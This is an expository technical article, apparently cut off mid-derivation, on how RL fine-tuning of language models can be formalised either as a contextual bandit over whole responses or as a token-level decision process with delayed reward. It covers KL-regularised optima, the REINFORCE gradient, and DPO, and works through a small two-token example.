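# Formal models of learning from whole-answer rewards in language model fine-tuning: contextual bandits and delayed-reward decision processes

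## Training a language model on one score per answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus, then fine-tune it by further adjusting its parameters with a narrower aim. In one widely used kind of fine-tuning, the model writes a complete answer to a question, a scoring procedure assigns the answer a single number, and an optimiser changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. An answer gets one number whether it is one word long or a thousand, and that number does not indicate which words raised or lowered it.

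Training a language model on one score per answer is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the version with human judges to two independent proposals in 2011 for learning an objective from comparisons between behaviours. OpenAI applied this version to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, then used the same methods for ChatGPT. A later variant replaces the human judges with a program that checks whether the answer is right. OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 made that variant prominent, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of the industry soon adopted it.

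### Tokens and the probability of a response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed, finite vocabulary. The input text is the prompt, x. The response, y, is the sequence of tokens y_1 to y_T that the model generates, normally ending with a special token that marks the end. The prefix at any point during generation is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far.

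For each prefix the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) sets out. The sampling program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until the end token appears or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

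π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The policy π is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each response or each next token. The product follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds without any assumptions about language. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and most of the algebra below uses that form.

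With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. A training run can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a model with random parameters would almost never produce a sensible one. Fine-tuning can work because the base model, the model before reward-based training, already concentrates its probability on a small set of plausible continuations.

### Where the score comes from

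For qualities such as helpfulness or clarity no formula exists, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This is a second network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula links the numbers to the comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ as

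P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

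OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the procedure. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team then fitted a six-billion-parameter reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy.

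The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. The amount added can differ between prompts because judges only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

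When an answer is either right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or model that marks a response correct (1) or incorrect (0). In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final boxed number and compares it with 77. For code, the verifier usually runs unit tests and gives 1 only if all of them pass, though some developers give partial credit. These checks can also be wrong, and checking only the final number leaves the reasoning before it unchecked.

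*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. Its developers used about 30,000 prompts, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The smaller of the two models in their results tables, with eight billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They gave a reward of 10 for a correct response, where most theory uses 1, and subtracted 10 from the reward for any response that hit the length limit without an end token. In practice, a "0 or 1" reward often has extra terms like this.

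Either way, the result is a sequence-level reward: one number for one complete response.

### A problem small enough to work by hand

Suppose there is a single prompt and every response consists of exactly two tokens from the vocabulary {a, b}, so no end token is needed. The starting model picks a or b as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After a, it picks a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8. After b, it picks each with probability 0.5. A verifier accepts only the response ba.

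| Response | First token × second token | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ab | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ba | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| bb | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.25, and the most probable response, ab, is wrong. A response that begins with a is wrong whatever its second token is, while one that begins with b still has an even chance of being correct. The verifier returns 0 for both ab and bb, so its score does not distinguish a response that failed at the first token from one that failed at the second.

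### Reward minus a penalty

Maximising expected reward alone can go badly when the reward comes from a fitted model, because the optimiser finds responses that the reward model overrates. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that optimising a reward model without any restraint makes the text less coherent. The usual restraint is a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref, which is a fixed copy of the model, normally the one that training started from. For each prompt the goal becomes to maximise

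J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref), where KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

and both averages run over responses drawn from π, the policy in training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π puts probability on responses that the reference model makes rare. The strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and departure. Only its size relative to the reward matters: the final eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 run used β = 0.05 with a reward of 10, which is the same objective as β = 0.005 with a reward of 1.

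In the toy problem, the reference is the starting model, which has zero divergence from itself and so scores J = 0.25. A policy that always answers ba earns reward 1, but its divergence is log(1/0.25), about 1.39, so it scores 1 − 1.39β. It beats the reference model only if β is below about 0.54. For any positive β, the policy with the highest J, called the regularised optimum, lies between these two and can be written in closed form.

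The penalty is optional. When the Tülu 3 developers lowered β, the model drifted further and its average score across benchmarks typically fell, even where the reward did not. Many builders of reasoning models have nevertheless dropped the penalty, so β = 0 is a common setting as well as a theoretical limit. Lambert's explanation is that correctness checks are harder to over-optimise than reward models and that long training runs benefit from the freedom to explore.

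### The REINFORCE gradient

To improve the policy, an optimiser needs to know how J changes with the model's parameters, θ. Summing over all responses is impossible, and a verifier is a program with no useful derivative. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE estimator (1992) gets round both obstacles. Leave out the penalty for a moment and write the expected reward as a sum over responses. The rewards do not depend on θ, so

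∇ Σ π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

Since the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, the right-hand side equals

Σ π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

This is an average over the model's own responses, so the training program can estimate it by sampling. The program draws a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

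Adding the penalty replaces r(x, y) with R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Because R depends on θ, the gradient has an additional term, −β E[ ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]. This term is zero because the expectation equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

The same identity permits a baseline. Subtract from the reward any number b that does not depend on the sampled response, and the expected gradient stays the same:

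∇J = E[ (R(x, y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value, so the arbitrary zero of a reward model does not affect the expected gradient. A simple baseline is the running average of past rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues favour the leave-one-out baseline, which samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the mean of the other k − 1. Among widely used algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares responses within a group, while PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains another network to estimate a baseline for every prefix.

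In the toy problem with β = 0, the true gradient with respect to one parameter, the log-odds of choosing b as the first token, is 0.125. Without a baseline, the correct response ba contributes 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the other three responses contribute nothing. With a baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.25, every response contributes. The correct ba gives +0.375, the two wrong responses that start with a give +0.125 each, and bb gives −0.125. The average is still 0.125, but the variance of a single sample falls by a third, from 0.047 to 0.031.

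The first token of bb was right and the second was wrong, but the single score applies to both. The contribution of bb to the update therefore has the wrong sign for the first token, and makes b less likely there. This error averages out over many samples, but may not within a single batch.

### One decision or many?

The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the REINFORCE update is also a sum, in which the same number R − b multiplies each token's gradient. This update can be interpreted in two ways. The first treats the whole response as one choice among four. This is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives one reward. The second treats each token as a separate choice that depends on the tokens before it, with the reward arriving after the last token. This is a token-level decision process, whose states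 are prefixes and whose actions are tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the whole answer or each token as an action, and some do both. The InstructGPT team call their setting a "bandit environment" but apply the KL penalty token by token. Ahmadian and colleagues favor treating the answer as one action, arguing that no true reward exists for an unfinished response. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) supports the token-level view with an experiment on IMDB film reviews. Its token-level version discounts the reward by a factor of 0.95 per step, so earlier tokens receive less. Removing the discount, which makes the problem equivalent to a bandit, left sentiment scores about the same but made the text markedly less natural. It also changed the training objective, which makes the comparison between the two formulations less direct.

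*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) gives a proof that learning token by token can need far fewer samples than searching among whole responses, but its token-level learner also receives a reward after every token, which a whole-answer score does not provide. In both cases, something else changed along with the description. If the prompt, policy, reward and penalty stay fixed, is producing an answer one decision or many, and what depends on how theorists describe it?

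## The whole answer as a single action: the contextual bandit model

Bandit problems are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and pulls one arm at a time, seeing only what that arm pays. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each pull, and the best arm can depend on it. Fine-tuning can be described this way by treating the prompt as the context and each complete response as an arm. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls this the completion-level view, and other papers call it sequence-level.

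### The definition

The model has four ingredients.

- **Prompts.** In each round the training program draws a prompt x from a fixed distribution ρ, independently of all earlier rounds.
- **Actions.** The action set 𝒴 contains every complete response up to the length limit. It is finite, though enormous.
- **Policy.** The learner draws one response y from π(y | x), and may change π between rounds.
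- **Reward.** The learner observes a score s, which may be random. Its average for a given prompt and response is r(x, y), and earlier rounds have no influence on it.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use this setup for language model training and extend it by letting the learner request several responses to the same prompt. The goal is to maximise J from the previous section, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, now averaged over prompts drawn from ρ. They measure a trained policy π by its shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the policy that maximises J.

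In the contextual bandit model, one answer cannot affect the next prompt. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, treats this as the deciding feature: training prompts come from a static dataset, so a response affects only its own reward. The condition fails in conversations and tool-use tasks, where an early answer changes what the model reads next. *SeeUPO* (2026) therefore classifies a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as a decision process with state transitions, even when each action is a whole response.

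### Deriving the regularised optimum

If the policy is free to choose any distribution for each prompt, maximising J for each prompt separately also maximises the average. So fix one prompt and drop x from the notation:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

The reward and the penalty can share one logarithm, because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). This gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

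The sum now looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution. Its values add up to

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z, the normaliser, turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = Z π*(y) into the second formula for J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, its value is β log Z, and any other policy falls short of that value by β KL(π, π*).

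The derivation requires β to be positive and π_ref to give every response some probability. Ordinary sampling from a language model meets the second condition, since exponentiated logits are never zero. The derivation also assumes that π can be any policy, but a network with limited parameters may be unable to represent π*.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) states the same closed form and notes that it holds only when the KL penalty is summed over the tokens of a response. Some training programs divide the penalty by the response's length. Because responses vary in length, this changes the objective, and π* then only approximates the optimum.

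For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

Raising one answer's reward by β relative to another's multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e, about 2.72. Only differences in reward appear, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter here either.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They argue that the penalty is part of the definition of the target, not just a safeguard added to reward maximisation, and that without it, maximising reward collapses the model onto a degenerate distribution. That is strictly true when only one response has the highest reward. When many responses tie at 1, as they often do under a verifier,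 maximising reward alone allows collapse onto one of them but does not require it.

### The toy problem at the level of whole responses

In the two-token problem, the verifier accepts only ba, which the starting model produces with probability 0.25. If exp(1/β) = 3, which makes β about 0.91, the formula multiplies the probability of ba by 3, keeps the other three answers' probabilities the same, and then rescales all four to sum to 1.

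| Response | Reference probability | Times exp(r/β) | Divided by Z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| ab | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.500 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |

The probability of the correct response rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The probabilities of the wrong responses all shrink by the same factor, so ab is still four times as likely as aa. The value of this policy is β log 1.5, about 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. Always answering ba would have a value of about −0.26, because at this β the penalty exceeds the reward.

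For any 0/1 reward, if the reference model is correct with probability p, the regularised optimum is correct with probability pw/(1 − p + pw), where w = exp(1/β). With w = 3, a success rate of one in a thousand rises only to about three in a thousand. Penalties used in practice are much weaker. The final Tülu 3 run used a penalty equivalent to β = 0.005 on a 0/1 reward, which makes w = exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷. With a pure 0/1 reward and w this large, the optimum is practically the reference model restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged, even if p is one in a billion. However, this optimum is only the target of training, and a run that never samples a correct response gets no signal that would move the model towards it.

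### How this differs from a textbook bandit

The most obvious difference from textbook bandit problems is the number of arms, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. Many textbook algorithms begin by pulling every arm once, and their guarantees weaken as the number of arms grows, so those guarantees, taken literally, are useless here.

Learning is still possible because the arms resemble one another. Two proofs that differ by a comma deserve the same reward, and a network that raises the probability of one usually raises the other too. Theorists express this by assuming that the reward depends on a limited number of features, for example that r(x, y) is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. For this linear case, Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm called XPO that comes within ε of the regularised optimum using on the order of d²/ε² scores, however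 many responses exist. The bound does not cover computing time, and they knew of no polynomial-time way to carry out XPO's optimisation step, even in the linear case.

The learner can also return to the same prompt. An advertiser shows one advertisement to a visitor and cannot replay the visit, but a training program can sample and score 16 responses to the same question. In the protocol of Foster and colleagues, the learner can use earlier scores to choose later responses. Comparison feedback, which needs at least two responses per prompt, is a variant that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to the literature on "dueling bandits". The advertiser also loses money on every poor choice, so textbook theory measures regret, the total loss over all rounds. In fine-tuning, a bad response during training wastes little more than the effort of generating and scoring it, and the goal is a final policy that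 performs well on new prompts.

The learner starts from a base model that already favours plausible responses, whereas the gambler in the bandit analogy starts out knowing nothing about the slot machines. The KL penalty keeps training from moving away from plausible responses too early.

The penalty also changes the theory of exploration. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the best average so far can abandon the better arm too early. If the better of two arms pays nothing on its first pull and the worse one pays 1, the worse arm's average stays above zero forever, so the gambler never returns to the better arm. Textbook algorithms prevent this by adding a bonus for arms they have rarely tried. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows that a KL-regularised learner does not need this bonus. The paper's algorithm fits a reward function to past scores by least squares,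 inserts it into the formula for π*, and samples from the result. With rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability (a third, in the toy problem), so an unlucky first score does not eliminate it.

They prove that the total regret after T rounds is at most of order

(1/β) × exp(2/β) × log T × log(N T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and the true one is among them. Growth of this kind is very slow in T, and the number of responses does not appear. The price is the factor exp(2/β). It equals 9 in the toy problem but is about 10¹⁷⁴ at β = 0.005, where the bound is empty. Wang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their own comparison: greedy sampling has the sharper guarantee when the penalty is strong, and algorithms with an exploration bonus have it when the penalty is weak. The theorem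 therefore explains why a strong penalty can stand in for deliberate exploration, and gives no such assurance for training runs that use a tiny penalty or none.

### What a 0/1 verifier simplifies

In a textbook bandit the payouts are random, so a single pull reveals little. To tell an arm that pays off 60% of the time from one that pays off 50% of the time, a gambler needs roughly 200 pulls of each before the gap reaches two standard errors. A program that checks answers usually gives the same response the same score each time, and its maximum score is 1, so a single reward of 1 proves that no other response to that prompt scores higher.

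Two papers with overlapping authors build on this point. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, train on a single prompt, which removes the context and leaves a multi-armed bandit with one arm per response. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, draw 32 prompts per round and sample one response to each. This is a batched contextual bandit, in which the learner chooses every action in a batch before seeing any of the rewards. Both papers use the correspondence to design simplified training experiments in which the update uses the raw reward without a baseline.

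The simplification helps more when the score is 1 than when it is 0. A score of 1 identifies a correct response to the prompt, but a score of 0 rules out only one of an enormous number of possible responses. If the policy stays fixed and is correct with probability p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average, which is four in the toy problem and a thousand when p is 0.001. The difficulty is therefore finding a correct response rather than estimating average rewards.

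Fine-tuning also has to do more than find a correct answer to a training prompt, which could simply be stored. The model must perform well on unseen prompts, and both papers list this among the ways in which fine-tuning is harder than a standard bandit. The KL penalty also makes the optimum a distribution over responses. In the toy problem, one success identifies ba as the best action, but the optimal policy π* answers ba only half the time.

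### From machine translation to chatbots

The bandit description predates chatbots. It came from machine translation, where a user can rate a translation much more quickly than a professional can write one. Researchers called the problem bandit structured prediction. The system produces an output with many interdependent parts, such as a sentence, and receives one score for the whole output.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, gave an algorithm for training a model that weights hand-designed features. The algorithm samples a translation, receives a loss between 0 and 1, and moves the weights away from that translation's features in proportion to the loss. Because the loss is 1 minus the reward, this is the REINFORCE update with a baseline of 1. They proved that the algorithm converges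 to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy.

The experiment simulated the user with a program that compared each translation with a hidden human one using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, and revealed only the score. The system had learned from parliamentary proceedings and had to adapt to news commentary. Its BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1, a little under half of the way to the 28.5 scored by a system trained directly on news translations. The learner only reordered a short list of candidate translations for each sentence, so the experiment did not involve the exponentially large action set that the theory allowed for.

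Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, removed that restriction by sampling whole translations word by word from a neural network. Learning from simulated scores alone improved French-to-English translation by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. They describe the earlier work as reinforcement learning in a decision process with one state, or a bandit. Simpler tasks such as character recognition had allowed learning from scratch, but translation needed a model that could already translate. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute this to the sampling step, because a nearly uniform policy produces random outputs and a sharply peaked one keeps producing the same outputs. Prior training puts the model between these extremes, where its samples are more useful for learning.

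Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested whether a translation model can still learn when ratings are as coarse and inconsistent as those people give. Their algorithm also shows that modelling the task as a bandit problem does not determine the learning method. They define the task as a bandit problem, with one rating per translation, but train a second network to predict the final rating from each partial translation and use its predictions as baselines.

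OpenAI's InstructGPT team later described the training of general-purpose assistants in the same way. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between this training and that of the interactive translation systems. The strength of the starting model and the source of the score had changed.

### Why theorists choose it, and the usual complaint

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, acknowledge that generation can be written as a token-by-token decision process. But they call the single-action view "a more useful abstraction" for their purposes, because appending a token has a deterministic result and the reward typically arrives only at the end. They care about whether a complete answer is correct, and a mathematics question can have millions of correct answers that differ in wording. With a 0/1 reward, a policy's expected reward is its accuracy.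 Their main guarantee, for learning from examples of good answers, depends on the number of candidate reward functions but not on the number or length of possible answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues give a related reason. In general reinforcement learning an agent must discover how its actions change the world, and a language model has nothing of that kind to discover. This permits simpler methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

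r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. The developer can then fit the policy directly to recorded comparisons.

The standard criticism of the contextual bandit model is that it ignores how a response is generated. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast the single score per response with practice in robotics, where researchers usually assume that the reward for a whole movement is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Fitting such a sum to human comparisons can spread credit over the steps that often occur in preferred movements, whereas a single score for a whole response does not divide credit among its parts. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) similarly objects that DPO and related methods use a preference model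 for complete responses, which does not represent preferences between unfinished ones, even though a language model must choose each token based on an unfinished response.

The complaint applies more strongly to some uses of the model than to its definition. The definition accurately describes the feedback as one score per response, and a bandit learner can still exploit the internal structure of responses, as the translation system of Nguyen and colleagues did. But the definition has no object that stands for a partial response. In the toy problem, it contains the four actions aa, ab, ba and bb, but nothing that represents having written b with the second token still to choose.

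## Each token as an action: a decision process with delayed reward

In the token-level model, a half-written response is a state, a situation in which the learner must choose the next token. In the toy problem, for example, having written b is a state. A problem in which each choice leads to a new state, where the learner chooses again, is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Text generation meets that condition trivially, because the state contains the whole history.

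### The definition

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, set out the correspondence.

- **States.** The state s_t is the prefix: the prompt x plus the tokens y_1 to y_{t−1}. The first state is the prompt alone.
- **Actions.** The action a_t is the next token, y_t.
- **Transitions.** The next state is the old prefix with the new token appended.
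- **Rewards.** Every token earns 0 except the last, which earns the score r(x, y).
- **Ending.** The process stops at the end token or at the length limit. Rewards usually add up without a discount for delay.

This decision process is unusual in two ways. Appending a token always has the same known result, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The states also form a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to a given prefix and generation never returns to an earlier prefix. The toy problem has seven states: the prompt, the prefixes a and b, and the four finished responses. For a real model, the tree has as many endpoints as there are possible responses, so describing the problem token by token does not by itself make it smaller.

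### The value of a prefix

The value V^π(s) is the average reward still to come from prefix s if the policy π writes the rest. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same average once the next token a is fixed. The difference between them is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

It measures how much better token a is than the policy's average choice at that point.

With a 0/1 verifier, the value of a prefix is the probability of finishing correctly from it, which is how *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) defines value. For the starting model in the toy problem, the value is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.5 after b and 0 after a. Choosing b first therefore has an advantage of +0.25, and choosing a first has −0.25. After b, token a has an advantage of +0.5 and token b has −0.5. After a, both tokens have an advantage of 0 because neither can make the answer correct.

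The wrong response bb now gets +0.25 for its first token and −0.5 for its second. The REINFORCE update with a baseline gave both tokens the same negative weight, although only the second was a mistake. Advantages would correct this, but they can't be computed from a single score, so a training program has to estimate them, for example with a learned critic.

The value of a prefix depends on the policy. An unfinished proof that is one easy step from completion has a low value if the model nearly always gets that step wrong, and its value rises when training corrects the error. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies models that can abandon an answer partway through, uses the same decision process and the same kind of value function on prefixes.

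### The Bellman equation and its regularised form

Values at neighbouring prefixes are tied together. Write s′ for the prefix s followed by token a. Then

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^π(s′) and V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the value of a finished response is 0, since no reward remains. This is the Bellman equation. In most decision processes the first line contains an average over possible next states, but here there is only one. To find the best achievable value V*, replace the average over tokens with a maximum. In the toy problem without a penalty, V* is 1 after b, 0 after a and 1 at the prompt.

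The KL penalty fits into the same scheme because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = Σ log(π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t))

Each token can therefore carry its own share of the penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* replaces the sampled log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each prefix, and the two versions agree on average. Open-source PPO programs usually apply a penalty at every token and add the score at the last one, as *DPO Meets PPO* describes, so only the score is delayed.

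At each prefix the learner then has to choose next-token probabilities that maximise

Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + V*(s′) − β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) ]

This is the one-prompt problem of the previous section, with tokens in place of responses and r(s, a) + V*(s′) in place of the score. The same algebra solves it:

V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp((r(s, a) + V*(s′))/β)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s))/β)

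The first line is a softened maximum. It is close to the best next token's value when β is tiny and to the average value under the reference model when β is large. Some papers include the term β log π_ref(a | s) in the Q-function, which changes the form of their equations but not the solution.

### Working backwards through the toy problem

The value of a prefix depends only on longer prefixes, so we start the calculation at the end. We again set exp(1/β) = 3, so β is about 0.91. The easiest quantity to track is exp(V*/β), because the equation above makes it a weighted average.

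A finished response has an exponentiated value of exp(r/β), which is 3 for ba and 1 for the others. After b, the reference model picks each token with probability 0.5, so the exponentiated value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. After a, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. At the prompt, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Reweighting the reference probabilities gives the policy. The first token is b with probability 0.5 × 2/1.5 = 2/3. After b, the next token is a with probability 0.5 × 3/2 = 3/4. After a, the reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 don't change, because neither continuation can lead to a reward. The correct response ba has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, the same as when the whole response was the action.

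Regularised values are no longer probabilities of success. V* after b is 0.91 × log 2, or about 0.63, but the optimal policy finishes correctly from there 75% of the time. The difference of 0.12 is the expected penalty for the remaining token.

### Three meanings of "delayed reward"

In the definition above, the final score may be any function of the finished response, and the earlier tokens need not be good or bad in themselves. The score could be a reward model's rating of tone, or the result of a program that compares a boxed number with the right answer. Theorists who write about delayed or outcome rewards often make additional assumptions, which differ from one theorist to another.

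Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that each step has its own hidden reward and that the learner sees only the sum. The learner can then try to recover the step rewards by least squares, choosing a reward function whose sums match the recorded totals. But errors can cancel, because a function that overrates one step and underrates another by the same amount still matches the total.

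Emadi assumes that each step is valid or invalid and that the outcome is 1 only if all of them are valid, so the hidden quantities multiply instead of adding. The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being valid, the expected number of valid steps is 99, but the probability that all 100 are valid is about 0.37. Training to maximize the number of valid steps can therefore produce arguments that are mostly correct but still invalid.

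The toy problem shows how these assumptions differ. Suppose a token's quality depends only on the token and its position, with b right in first place and a right in second. The rule "all steps must be right" then reproduces the verifier's scores exactly. Counting right steps does not, since it gives 2 to ba, 1 to aa and bb, and 0 to ab. Adding up any other values for the tokens in each position also fails. The verifier gives aa and ab the same score, so a and b would have to be worth the same in second place, but it gives 1 to ba and 0 to bb.

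The distinction disappears if a step's reward may depend on the whole prefix. Any final score can then be written as a sum whose terms are all 0 except the last, and any 0/1 score as a product whose factors are all 1 except the last. Assuming a hidden sum or product is therefore substantive only with a further restriction, such as a limited class of candidate step rewards or states that merge many prefixes. Emadi merges prefixes by treating differently worded lines with the same logical content as one state. Jia and colleagues prove their theorem for decision processes in general, and they point out that in the usual token-level setup the last state already contains the entire response. The number of samples needed for learning depends heavily on which of these structures holds.

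Real verifiers follow the product rule only approximately. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in mathematics the validity of the steps often nearly determines whether the answer is right, but that the two are only loosely related in tasks where steps affect success indirectly. Even in mathematics, a program that checks only the final number returns 1 for a solution that reaches the correct number through an invalid step, although the product of the step validities is 0.

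### The DPO loss and its first reading

Direct preference optimisation gives a concrete case in which a whole-answer description and a token-by-token description lead to one and the same algorithm. In the previous section's formula for the reward in terms of π*, the term β log Z(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. For a recorded comparison in which a judge preferred response y_w to response y_l, the Bradley-Terry formula therefore becomes

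P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log(π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and minimise the average negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons:

L(θ) = −E log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

That is the DPO loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so the model gives each response in a pair a probability of 1/2 of being preferred, and the weight is β/2. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the weight is close to 0. In the paper's experiments,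 training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

This derivation treats the response as one action, without using prefixes. The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) represents the reward of the entire response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

### The same loss, token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, began from the token-level process instead. Taking logarithms in the formula for π*(a | s) gives

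β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

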